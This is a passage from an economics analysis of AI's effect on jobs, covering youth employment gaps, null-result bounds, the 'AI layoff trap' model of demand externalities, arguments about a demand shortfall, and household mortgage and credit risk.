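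It is still unclear whether AI caused the gap. Two findings support the idea that it did. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which weakens the theory that expensive borrowing caused it. The most serious problem is that the gap may reflect differences in education. Before any adjustment, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. When the three economists adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to 9 points and is barely distinguishable from chance. A poor job market for all graduates would produce the same pattern. So would AI if it mainly replaces what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment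 would remove part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

ADP's records may exaggerate the employment gap, which is larger there than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists' summary of their work, traces the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. Using government records, Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, still found a relative decline of 12.4% in employment for workers aged 22 to 24 by mid-2025, and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

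In the worst case, AI caused the whole gap and none of the missing young workers found other jobs. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them worked in exposed occupations, so the missing jobs would be at most 1.2% of the total. Since young workers earn less than average, this would have lowered the labour share by no more than about 0.6 percentage points, whereas the official series has fallen by 2.1 points since 2022.

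Evidence from other countries is mixed. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to government records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving 2.8% of their time. Humlum and Vestergaard compared users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average changes of more than about 1%. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were far less capable. In a 2026 follow-up, they report that the decline in early-career jobs in Denmark is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage staff to use AI, which weakens the case that AI caused it.

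Since late 2022, firms in France have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). This closely resembles the American pattern. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general slowdown.

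A general slowdown could even create a gap that looks as if AI caused it. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their workers first enter at 22 or later and need employers to be hiring then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that need no degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds. The reply is reasonable but doesn't settle the matter, because the gap shrinks so much after they adjust for education.

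### What a finding of no effect can rule out

Most studies that compare occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones, across all ages, find no clear loss of jobs. Meng and Chen (2026) ask how much displacement these findings leave possible in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*

Meng and Chen start from surveys of how people spend their working time. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their work hours and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, which works out to about 20 minutes saved per hour of use. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, an occupation that used AI for 10% of its hours would lose roughly 3.6% of its jobs. Meng and Chen use this rate, a 0.36% job loss for each 1% of hours spent using AI, as their benchmark for full conversion.

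Next they re-estimate two published comparisons, one by the Budget Lab at Yale and one by Chandar, using the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. They take the largest loss within each 95% confidence interval and express it in the same units. A study rules out full conversion only if this upper bound is below the benchmark.

| Comparison | Period | Employment in exposed relative to less exposed occupations (95% interval) | Upper bound | Benchmark |
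|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab | Early 2022 to early 2026 | +1.3% (−5.0% to +7.6%) | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Chandar | Late 2022 to early 2025 | +0.6% (−4.9% to +6.3%) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Neither comparison can rule out that employers turned all of the saved time into job cuts. Both are also compatible with no losses, and both central estimates are slightly positive. AI use was too low over these years for a survey of this precision to detect such a loss. Converting the full 2.2% of hours saved into job cuts would remove about one job in 45, which would be painful but far short of the 10.2% unemployment in Citrini's memo. The intervals around both estimates do exclude a relative loss of much more than 5% in exposed occupations.

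The Budget Lab result is very close. One variant, which removes the trend from 2015 to 2019, at first seemed to exclude full conversion. When Meng and Chen raised the number of simulated samples from 499 to nearly two million, the upper bound was 0.38, still above the 0.36 that represents full conversion, so the variant did not exclude it. They also chose several settings after seeing the results, and they assume that AI hours rise in proportion to an occupation's exposure score, which nobody has verified occupation by occupation. The time surveys ask workers about their own use, so they may miss work done by an unattended agent, such as one that handles invoices overnight.

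Danish data give a tighter limit. Meng and Chen calculate from Humlum and Vestergaard's figures that at most about 35% of the time AI saved could have become lost jobs, assuming that only young workers lost jobs. Full conversion would be 100% on this measure, and the resemblance to the American benchmark of 0.36 is a coincidence. The calculation also assumes that people who used AI because their employer encouraged it save as much time as other users. With a different estimate of how many people the encouragement affected, the limit rises to about 43%.

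### Why a capability score is not a displacement rate

The employment data show little disruption compared with what AI systems can now do. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to complete, and measures how often evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

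A 41.3% success rate does not mean that AI has taken 41.3% of freelance work, let alone of all work, because clients do not know in advance which projects the agent will get right. Suppose a freelancer charges $600, an attempt by the agent costs $30, and checking it costs $100 of somebody's time. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the agent first costs $715 on average ($130, plus $600 in 97.5% of cases), which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it costs about $482. The client starts to save money at a success rate of about 22%. Demand for freelancers could therefore hardly change while the success rate climbs from 2.5% to 20%, and then drop within months. This is one reason why steady employment figures offer only limited reassurance.

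Even after that point, the effect on employment depends on how much more work clients order at the lower price. In this example, freelancers still do 58.7% of the projects, so they would be as busy as before if the number of projects grew by 70%.

Most jobs also differ from the projects in the index. A freelancer receives a brief and delivers a file, but an employee spends much of the week working out what needs to be done, answering for mistakes and dealing with people who want different things. A firm has to reorganise such work before it can use agents for it. Some early adopters have even hired more people. Meng and Chen cite a study by Baird and colleagues that links firms' adoption of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, with more entry-level hiring.

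AI use has grown far more slowly than AI capability. The best score on the index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, while the fraction of work hours in which Americans use AI rose by about half in about a year and a half. The employment data also predate the systems people now worry about. The payroll records Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed end in June 2026, and the Budget Lab comparison ends in March, months before any agent had completed two-fifths of the projects in the index.

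## When lost wages become lost sales

Few workers have lost their jobs to AI so far. If many did, they would buy less, and the firms that laid them off would be among those losing sales. Managers can foresee this, so anyone who predicts a spiral of layoffs has to explain why firms would lay off workers anyway.

### Why firms might automate away their own customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, offer an explanation that does not require anyone to be short-sighted. They published their first version eight days after the Citrini essay, and they set out to test its claim that the spiral has no natural brake. Their model has N identical firms selling the same kind of product. At first people do every task, at a wage of w per task. AI can do each task for c, so automating a task saves

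s = w − c

Each firm also pays to integrate AI into its business, and this gets more expensive as the firm moves from easy tasks to harder ones. Once a firm has automated a share *a* of its tasks, integrating AI into the next one costs *k* × *a*.

Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on these firms' products. Those who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their pay through new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces total spending on the firms' products by

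ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms share the market equally, so the one that automates loses only ℓ/N in sales and its rivals lose the rest. Economists call the rivals' lost sales a demand externality, because the firm that cut its wage bill does not count them.

A firm stops automating when the next task would save no more than it costs in integration and the firm's own lost sales. If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole of ℓ:

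share each firm automates on its own = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

share that maximises joint profit = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.4 per task, so s is 0.6. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products and recover a fifth of any lost pay, so ℓ is 0.4. With ten firms and k = 1, each firm loses only 0.04 in sales from each task it automates. It therefore automates 56% of its tasks, although the firms' combined profit would be highest if each automated 20%.

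When every firm automates the same share *a* of tasks, profit per task changes by s*a* − ℓ*a* − k*a*²/2 compared with no automation. It rises by 0.02 at 20% automation but falls by 0.045 at 56%, leaving owners poorer than they would be with no automation. Workers lose much more, since their total income drops by 45%, compared with 16% at the joint optimum.

Foreseeing this does not help an individual firm, because automating 56% of its tasks is its best choice whatever the other nine do. If the others automate 56%, the firm's profit per task falls by 0.045 if it does the same and by 0.11 if it holds back at 20%. If the others hold back at 20%, its profit per task rises by 0.085 if it automates 56% and by 0.02 if it holds back too.

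More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would automate 20%, because it would bear all the lost sales itself. Two firms would each automate 40%, and a hundred firms would each automate almost 60%.

### Which policies change the decision

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask which policies would bring firms closer to the joint optimum. Their formulas give these results for the ten firms in the example:

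| Policy | What changes for a firm | Share automated | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 56% | 20% |
| Basic income for everyone | Sales rise by the same amount whatever the firm does | 56% | 20% |
| Tax on profits | It keeps the same fraction of profit whatever it does | 56% | 20% |
| Workers receive all profits | Some of the profit returns as sales | 53% | 20% |
| Pact among five of the ten firms | Members count half of the lost sales | 40% (members) | 20% |
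| Retraining that raises recovered pay from 20% to 60% | Each layoff costs half as many sales | 58% | 40% |
| Tax of 0.36 per automated task | It pays for the sales its rivals lose | 20% | 20% |

Basic income, a regular cash payment to every person, raises sales but does not change what a firm gains from one more layoff, because employed and laid-off workers receive the same amount. The pact to limit automation fails because each member would earn more by cheating, and the others could not easily see how much it had automated. Retraining narrows the gap between actual and optimal automation mostly by making automation less harmful, which raises the optimal level towards what firms were already doing.

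The tax works because it equals ℓ(1 − 1/N), the loss a firm imposes on its rivals. But firms benefit only if they get the revenue back. Without a refund, profit per task in the example falls by 0.052, slightly more than it does with no tax. The government could instead spend the money on retraining, which would reduce ℓ and so the tax required. To levy the tax, the government would have to measure how many tasks each firm has automated, and a country that acted alone might drive the work abroad.

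The ranking is narrow because its benchmark is the firms' joint profit. A basic income that did nothing to slow automation could still keep people housed and fed. The ranking also reverses if automation becomes cheap enough. If k in the example fell from 1 to 0.2, automating everything would maximise joint profit, so there would be no excess automation for a tax per task to correct. Profit per task would be 0.1 higher than without AI, and workers would have lost 80% of their income. In that case, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits.

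### Where the missing money goes

The weakest premise of the basic model is that the money a firm stops paying in wages never returns as spending on the firms' products. When a firm automates a task in the example, 0.4 goes to an AI supplier and up to 0.6 becomes profit, and both are income that someone could spend.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption for owners. If owners spent 30% of their profits on the firms' products, automation in the example would fall only from 56% to about 55%. In a version without integration costs, the externality disappears if owners spend at least ℓ/s of their profits this way, or two-thirds in the example. They argue that real owners spend much less, because wealthy people already have the ordinary goods they want and put extra income into luxuries or savings. Firms that make ordinary goods, such as cheap furniture, cannot quickly switch to making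 luxuries such as yachts.

That explains why makers of cheap furniture would lose sales, but yacht builders would gain them. Total spending falls only if the money isn't spent on anything. The basic model also produces no unsold goods, because firms always make and sell the same quantity and weaker demand lowers the price. Cheaper products therefore make up for some of the workers' loss, but the model leaves this out because it measures their income in money.

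Interest rates are the most serious difficulty. Automation moves income to owners, who save more of it than workers do. In a smoothly working economy, the extra saving pushes interest rates down until other people borrow and spend it, and total spending recovers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their tax would be unjustified in such an economy. Their partial-equilibrium model covers one sector and takes the rest of the economy as given. It has no saving, investment or interest rate, so it cannot be used to determine whether spending recovers.

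They argue that the loss is real if interest rates are already near zero and cannot fall far enough, or if laid-off workers cannot borrow against future pay. Only the first condition directly explains lost sales. Workers who cannot borrow suffer more, but if interest rates can fall, someone else can still spend the money. Fornaro and Wolf study the same externality in a model that includes a central bank.

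The model predicts falling profits during mass layoffs, which would be a sign of the trap because cheaper production normally raises profits. So far, American profit margins have been widening because prices have risen faster than unit labour costs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a vulnerability, not a diagnosis of the present economy.

### Two responses to the layoff trap

Two later papers keep the idea that firms depend on one another's payrolls or on who receives the gains from automation, but they reach different conclusions.

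Banerjee and Wang (2026) argue in *The Reverse Big Push* that a firm can sometimes do better by keeping its specialists than by automating. In their model of a regional economy, a firm that keeps its specialists can charge more and needs less AI for each dollar of sales, but it has to pay salaries even when business is slow. Suppose a design studio keeps 90 cents of each sales dollar after AI fees with a full team, and 70 cents if it automates, which saves $200,000 in salaries. The team is worth keeping if sales exceed $1 million, because the extra 20 cents per dollar then more than covers the $200,000.

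Now suppose each local firm would sell $1.1 million if all of them kept their teams, because staff spend their pay locally, and $0.9 million if all of them automated. Either situation can last. Every firm earns more in the first, but once all have automated, a firm that rebuilt its team alone would lose money. Each firm therefore needs a reason to expect that others will rehire. Banerjee and Wang show that a temporary payment from automated firms to those with teams can restore the first situation. The payment needs no public money and can end once the teams return, whereas the tax in the layoff trap has to continue for as long as layoffs reduce sales.

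Local demand shrinks in the model because AI fees go to a supplier outside the region. A city can lose money this way, and so can a country that imports its AI. But the supplier's staff and shareholders can spend that money where they live, so the model does not show that spending would fall worldwide or in a country with its own AI industry.

In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) lets prices and interest rates adjust freely, which eliminates the shortage of buyers. Automation can still reduce long-run consumption in a scenario where AI makes existing equipment obsolete, pushes workers into lower-skilled jobs and enriches few households. Consumption rises instead when productivity gains are larger, less equipment becomes obsolete and ownership is wider.

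Ownership alone matters little in the unfavourable scenario. Raising domestic households' share of automation profits from zero to 60% increases total consumption by only 1.5%. Bayraktar assumed the strength of the obsolescence and skill effects and calls the scenario a stress test. The scenario suggests that people could become poorer without a collapse in demand, but not that this is likely.

### How far output could fall

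In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas uses an imagined island to illustrate how large a shortage of spending could become if savings went unused. The island has 100 workers and 10 owners. Machines take over both fishing and coconut picking, so the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

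The workers on this island could still catch fish for one another, unless the owners also controlled the sea and the trees. Restrepo's guarantee about wages similarly depends on displaced workers still being able to get land and energy.

Imas then puts numbers on a larger economy in which output is whatever people want to buy. Households spend a fixed baseline amount plus a fraction of their income, and savings do not finance any investment. Each dollar spent becomes income, part of which people spend again, so

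output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − average propensity to consume)

Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners 20 cents. Before AI, labour's share of income is 60%:

- average propensity = 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.62
- output = 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100

AI then cuts labour's share to 5% and prices by 30%. Because people already have most of what they want, cheaper goods raise baseline spending only from 38 to 40:

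- average propensity = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235
- output = 40 ÷ 0.765 ≈ 52

The economy can produce more than before, but output falls by almost half.

Adding investment to the model does not necessarily help. In the extended version, investment starts at 15% of output and would have to rise above 50% to keep output at 100 after wages fall. Imas thinks firms would be unlikely to find enough profitable projects for that. If interest rates cannot fall far enough, output drops to about 37, as weak sales discourage investment, which weakens sales further.

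Despite these numbers, Imas thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy, for four reasons:

1. Labour's share would have to fall very far, and the change is likely to be gradual.
2. People keep finding new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and foreign travel.
3. New products for wealthy customers would give firms something to invest in.
4. Governments would step in, for instance with social insurance or a public fund that pays dividends.

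The first reason is weaker than it looks, because with baseline spending at 40, output in the example starts to fall once labour's share has dropped by only three points, to about 57%. The size of the fall in wages therefore matters less than what happens to baseline spending and investment. At a labour share of 5%, baseline spending would have to nearly double, to 76.5, to keep output at 100.

American experience supports the other three reasons better. Labour's share has fallen by about eleven points since 2000. With the same propensities and no change in baseline spending, the formula would predict a fall in output of about 18%. Output instead grew substantially, because over 25 years people found new things to buy, firms invested and governments borrowed. A change of similar size within four years would leave much less time for these adjustments.

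### "Ghost GDP" as a claim about spending

Citrini's phrase "ghost GDP" makes more sense if it means income that its recipients do not spend. Even then, "ghost" is misleading, because the 48 units of output lost in Imas's example are never produced and so are not in GDP.

Citadel Securities (2026) attacks the literal version in its reply to Citrini, since output cannot rise unless some kind of spending rises with it. The reply accepts that owners spend less of an extra dollar than workers do, but points out that profits "can be reinvested, distributed, taxed, or spent". It concludes that a lasting slump would require all of the following:

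- much faster adoption of AI
- almost complete replacement of human labour
- no response from government budgets
- hardly any investment to absorb the savings
- computing capacity that can grow without limit

The last condition depends on a limit to automation that Citrini leaves out. Rapid automation would increase demand for computing and push up its price, and firms would stop replacing people wherever computing became more expensive than labour. In the layoff trap, a higher price for AI lowers s. If AI cost 0.6 per task instead of 0.4, each firm would automate 36% of its tasks instead of 56%. But the joint optimum would also fall, from 20% to zero, so the gap would remain 36 percentage points.

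The conditions on Citadel's list are stricter than necessary. Total spending can fall even when investment is substantial, if investment grows by less than the extra saving and the government or foreigners don't make up the difference. A delay of a year or two in the government's response would be enough for a recession.

In Citrini's scenario, labour's share falls by ten points, which moves income worth about 10% of GDP from workers to owners. If workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20, consumption falls by 7% of GDP before any knock-on effects. If they spend 80 and 40 cents instead, it falls by 4%. Citadel put AI investment in early 2026 at $650 billion a year, or 2% of GDP. Citrini's scenario has data-centre spending of $600 billion to $800 billion a year, so most of it was already happening before the slump began. To offset the fall in consumption, some other kind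 of spending would have to grow by roughly two to three and a half times the whole AI build-out of 2026.

That makes Citrini's recession more plausible than Citadel allows, if wages do fall so far in four years. But it does not show that the recession would be permanent, because the calculation leaves out cheaper credit, public borrowing and lower prices, all of which could raise spending.

Saving can fail to become investment even when financial markets are busy. If an owner uses profits to buy existing shares, the seller receives the money, but nobody has built anything yet. The savings finance new output only when the seller or a later recipient spends them on something like a new factory, a new house or a holiday. That spending may not happen if firms expect too few customers to justify building, or if interest rates cannot fall far enough to persuade them to invest.

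The figures for early 2026 do not suggest that income shifting towards owners was going unspent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that business investment overtook consumer spending as the largest contributor to US growth in the first quarter, and they read this as an early sign of strain on consumers. But it also means that firms were investing heavily, which has to happen if the shift in income is not to reduce total spending.

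Lichtenberg reported that, in the debate over Citrini's essay, the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person rose while wages stagnated. The episode shows that workers can miss out on growth for decades. But because output kept rising, it is poor evidence that stagnant wages cause demand to collapse.

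### How much of the spending comes from high earners

The depth of Citrini's recession rests partly on the claim that the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending. Other estimates are lower, and differ among themselves by a factor of two:

| Estimate | Top tenth's share | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics, 2025 | 45.8% | Income after tax, minus an estimate of saving |
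| Consumer Expenditure Surveys, 2024 | 22.9% | Households report what they spend |
| Official prototype, 2023 | 25.7% | Survey results adjusted to match total spending in the national accounts |

Moody's put the top tenth's share of spending at 49.2% until it changed how it accounts for taxes, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Even the lower, revised figure is hard to reconcile with their income. The economist Antoine Levy points out that, on most estimates, the top tenth receive only 30% to 37% of income after taxes and benefits. They also save more than other people, so their share of spending should be lower still. Mark Zandi, who produces the Moody's estimate, is confident that the share has risen over the past three decades but much less sure of its level.

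The surveys probably err in the other direction. Horwich (2026) reports in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* that they now capture less than 60% of the consumer spending in the national accounts, partly because they leave out items such as employer-paid health care. The richest households are also reluctant to answer. The prototype fills in the missing categories and still puts the share at about a quarter, with little change since 2000.

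If the top tenth's true share lies between 25% and 37%, Citrini's "more than half" is too high, and white-collar layoffs would do less damage. Citrini guesses that discretionary spending would fall by 3% to 4%. If that cut scales with the top tenth's share, it would be roughly 1.5% to 3%, which is still large for the loss of one white-collar job in fifty.

Evidence that the rich are pulling away from other consumers is also mixed. Moody's estimates that spending by the top tenth grew by 62% in the five years to the third quarter of 2025, not adjusted for inflation. The New York Fed's household panel, which Horwich also describes, shows that spending has grown since 2020 by 36% for the top third of earners and 29% for the bottom third. Fortune (2026) reports a Moody's analysis that found spending by the bottom 80% has grown by about 4.5% a year since the pandemic, barely ahead of inflation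 at 3.9% a year. By August the gap seemed to be narrowing (Liebergen, 2026, *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing*), although economists warned that borrowing might be hiding the true picture.

The top tenth of earners also includes lawyers who live on salaries and investors who live on shares. AI could shift income from the lawyers to the investors, leaving the group's total income unchanged while its spending fell. The effect depends on how much of an extra dollar people spend, which can't be inferred from a group's share of total spending.

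People seem to spend very little of what they gain when share prices rise. Bayraktar combines Federal Reserve figures on who owns shares with estimates of how much households spend when their wealth rises. The wealthiest tenth own 87.4% of shares and spend about 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends about 7.5 cents. On average, a dollar of extra share wealth leads to about 1.6 cents of spending. A $10 trillion rise in share prices would therefore add only about $164 billion, or half a percent of GDP. People would probably spend more of a dollar paid out as a dividend than of a dollar's rise in a share price, so 1.6 cents is too low as a general estimate of how much owners spend from each dollar of profit.

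Bayraktar then weighs these gains against losses to workers, and finds the United States close to the boundary between his favourable and unfavourable scenarios. For each dollar of AI gains, he counts 1.6 cents of spending by shareholders, 0.5 cents of extra income for workers in general and a loss of 2.5 cents for exposed workers, which leaves a shortfall of 0.36 cents. He assumed the two figures for workers, and every range he tries includes values that turn the shortfall into a surplus, so we cannot tell from this calculation which side of the boundary the country is on.

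### When the problem is too little saving

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) presents a much older model that reaches a bleak result for the opposite reason. Its economy shrinks because people save too little. Imas explains how this happens.

People in the model work when young and live on their savings when old, and those savings pay for the economy's buildings and machines. Some workers write software that helps make goods, while others provide services that only people can perform. When software starts to last longer, programmers are in great demand at first because their work keeps its value, and their rising wages increase saving. But old code accumulates and reduces the need for new code, just as a chess program that beats everyone removes the need for a better one. Programmers then move into services and push down wages there too. Young people with lower wages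 save less, so the next generation has fewer machines to work with, which lowers wages again.

In one simulation, the share of code that survives from one period to the next rises from zero to 70%. National income rises 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. The capital stock shrinks by 65% and wages fall by 25%. The result depends heavily on the saving rate. The young save 20% of their income, but if they save 85%, everyone is permanently better off. Each period lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments and pension funds would have a long time to respond.

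The two routes call for different remedies. Giving money to people who will spend it helps if demand is too weak, but could make things worse if capital is running down. In that case, the money should go to people who will save or invest it. Imas suggests that spreading ownership of capital widely could help in both cases, because households would have dividends to spend while keeping the assets.

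US households saved 3.6% of their after-tax income in March 2026, the lowest rate since late 2022. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite this as a sign that consumers are under strain. On its own, the figure is at least as consistent with falling saving as with a glut of unspent profits. But the figure can't be used to distinguish the two, because household saving excludes the profits that companies keep, where much of the income from AI would first appear.

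## Household and business loans that depend on wages

When a worker loses her salary, shops lose some sales. If she also stops paying her mortgage, the lender takes a loss and may lend less to people who still have jobs. Credit can therefore spread the damage well beyond the households that lost income, which is how the slump in Citrini's memo starts to become a financial crisis.

### From a missed payment to fewer loans

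Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans, funded by $90 million of deposits and $10 million of shareholders' capital, and regulators require capital worth at least 10% of loans. (Real rules also adjust for the riskiness of each loan.) Some borrowers lose their jobs, and the bank writes off $2 million of loans. Depositors lose nothing, but the remaining $8 million of capital supports only $80 million of loans. The bank still has $98 million of loans, so unless it can raise new capital, it has to let borrowers repay $18 million without making new loans to replace them. Deposits also shrink by $18 million as borrowers repay.

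When banks offer fewer mortgages, fewer people can buy houses, and prices fall. A borrower who loses her job can normally sell her house and repay the loan, but not if the house is now worth less than she owes. The bank then repossesses the house, sells it at a loss and has even less capital to lend against.

Regulators can interrupt this loop by letting banks run their capital down. If they lowered the requirement in the example from 10% to 8%, the bank's $8 million would support $100 million of loans, so the bank would not have to cut lending. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) explains that UK banks hold an extra 2% of capital partly for this purpose.

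Deposit insurance and central-bank lending work at a later stage. The US insurer covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most households have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. A central bank can lend cash to a sound bank that cannot sell its loans quickly. Neither replaces lost capital, so a bank whose depositors are protected may still turn away new borrowers.

### How default risk rises as income falls

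Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, gives a formula for the first step, from lost income to default:

chance of default in a year = Φ(−ln(r) ÷ σ)

Here r is the borrower's income divided by her debt payments, and σ measures how much her income varies. Φ is the standard normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. The formula gives the chance that a bad year pushes her income below her debt payments.

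Chen's example is a borrower with good credit whose income is 1.5 times her debt payments and whose σ is 0.20. The formula gives these results:

| Permanent loss of income | Income ÷ debt payments | Chance of default in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 2% |
| 10% | 1.35 | 7% |
| 20% | 1.20 | 18% |
| 30% | 1.05 | 40% |

Each further 10% of lost income does more harm than the one before. Greater insecurity would also raise the borrower's chance of default, from 2% to 9% if σ rose to 0.30 and her income stayed the same.

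Chen chose the inputs instead of fitting them to loan records, so the example is an illustration rather than an estimate. Its debt payments take two-thirds of the borrower's income, which is very heavy for someone with good credit and overstates her difficulty in repaying. But the formula also understates that difficulty by assuming she can spend her entire income on debt, with nothing for food or heating. The example also assumes she has no savings, working spouse or house to sell.

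The steepening curve also applies to pay cuts, not to layoffs, where defaults rise roughly in line with job losses. If one in five members of a group loses all their income and the rest keep their full pay, the group's income falls by 20%. The default rate is then about 22%, even if every laid-off borrower defaults. If three in ten are laid off, it is about 31%, well below the 40% in the table.

Chen argues that higher default risk for individual borrowers would become a systemic crisis only if three conditions held together:

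1. The income losses last, so borrowers cannot wait for things to improve.
2. Many borrowers lose income at the same time, for instance because they do similar work in the same city.
3. Borrowers cannot refinance, and lenders cannot or will not change the terms of their loans.

AI could bring about the first two if it permanently replaced certain kinds of workers. The third depends on interest rates and house prices, so Chen treats it as independent of AI, but layoffs in a city would also push down house prices there.

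Changing the terms of a loan can make default much less likely. A $400,000 mortgage at 6.5% over 30 years costs about $2,530 a month. If the lender extends it to 40 years and cuts the rate to 4.5%, the payment drops to about $1,800. For Chen's borrower after a 30% loss of income, a cut of that size would raise the ratio of income to payments from 1.05 to 1.48 and lower the chance of default from 40% to under 3%. The lender gives up interest but may still lose less than it would by repossessing the house. A borrower with no income can't afford $1,800 either, so loan modification helps people who find worse-paid work far more than it helps people who find none.

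### Why mortgages to good borrowers are the new concern

Citrini's mortgage scenario concerns people whose finances were strong when they borrowed. Lenders usually check credit scores, which record past repayment, and payslips, which show current income. Neither helps a lender judge whether a machine will be doing the borrower's job eight years into a thirty-year loan. White-collar workers also tend to have large mortgages, so each lost salary puts more debt at risk.

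A down payment gives the lender a good deal of protection. Suppose a lawyer buys a $500,000 house with 20% down, borrows $400,000 and soon loses her job. If local prices have fallen by 10%, she can sell for $450,000, pay $27,000 in selling costs and still repay the loan. If prices have fallen by 20%, she is $24,000 short after selling costs. Large losses for lenders therefore require both lost incomes and a substantial fall in house prices. Borrowers who bought years ago are safer still, because most have repaid part of the loan and seen their house gain value.

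American homeowners had plenty of this protection at the end of 2025. They owed $13.8 trillion on mortgages, but very few owed more than their house was worth, according to the Federal Reserve's *Borrowing by Businesses and Households*, part of its May 2026 stability report. Late payments were near the low end of their historical range, and household debt was at its lowest relative to GDP in more than 25 years. The Fed's November report similarly found that most homeowners still had substantial equity and that households' ability to repay was sound, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese news summary.

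Most of the current strain is elsewhere. Some recent buyers with small down payments are struggling, especially those with government-backed loans meant for first-time buyers, people on modest incomes and veterans. The share of car loans in arrears is higher than it has been about 90% of the time. KSL's *US household credit troubles ticked up at end of 2025*, citing New York Fed data, reported that mortgage arrears worsened in late 2025, especially in low-income areas with weakening job markets. This is evidence that job markets affect mortgages, but if AI replaces well-paid professionals, trouble should appear in richer areas first.

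If 5% of US mortgages by value defaulted and lenders lost 30% on each, the total loss would be roughly $210 billion, or 0.7% of GDP. If falling house prices raised the default rate to 15% and the loss on each mortgage to 40%, the total would be roughly $830 billion, or 2.6% of GDP. Banks would bear only part of either loss, because investors and government-backed guarantors carry much of the risk on American mortgages.

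### What happened when imports took the jobs

The best evidence on how displaced workers handle their debts comes from *Import Competition and Household Debt* (Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues, 2022), which studies American regions that lost manufacturing work after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The paper uses a 5% sample of US credit records and compares regions by how cheaply foreign firms could ship the goods that local factories made. Imports did more damage where shipping was cheap.

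Household debt more than doubled between 1999 and 2007 in both the most and the least exposed regions, but it grew 20 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth. A more careful estimate is smaller, at 2 to 4 extra points for a typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation). People in the damaged regions had less income and borrowed more, mostly through existing homeowners taking out larger mortgages against houses that had gained value. The effect was concentrated in places where house prices were rising quickly.

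The borrowing stopped when house prices fell, although Chinese imports kept growing. Households in the worst-hit regions were then more likely to fall behind on their mortgages and lose their homes. Barrot and colleagues also found that people in these regions consistently underestimated how long unemployment would last, which would help explain why they borrowed to get through a loss that proved lasting.

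For several years after the China shock, displaced workers kept up their payments by drawing on home equity, so arrears were a late warning. The low arrears of 2026 are therefore less reassuring. Citrini assumes that its well-paid households run out of savings after two or three quarters. Many could keep paying for much longer by borrowing against their homes, but they would owe more when they defaulted. An earlier sign would be unusually fast growth in mortgage balances in cities with many exposed jobs. National household debt has been roughly flat for two years after inflation, but the total could easily hide rapid growth in a few cities.

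Chen mentions two regional slumps that went further. When Detroit's car industry collapsed in the 2000s, house prices fell by 40% and foreclosures tripled. After Houston's energy bust in the 1980s, prices fell by 30% and many savings-and-loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, failed. Chen gives no source for these figures, and lost wages were only part of the cause. Detroit's slump overlapped with the national housing crash, and many Texan lenders had made reckless loans on commercial property.

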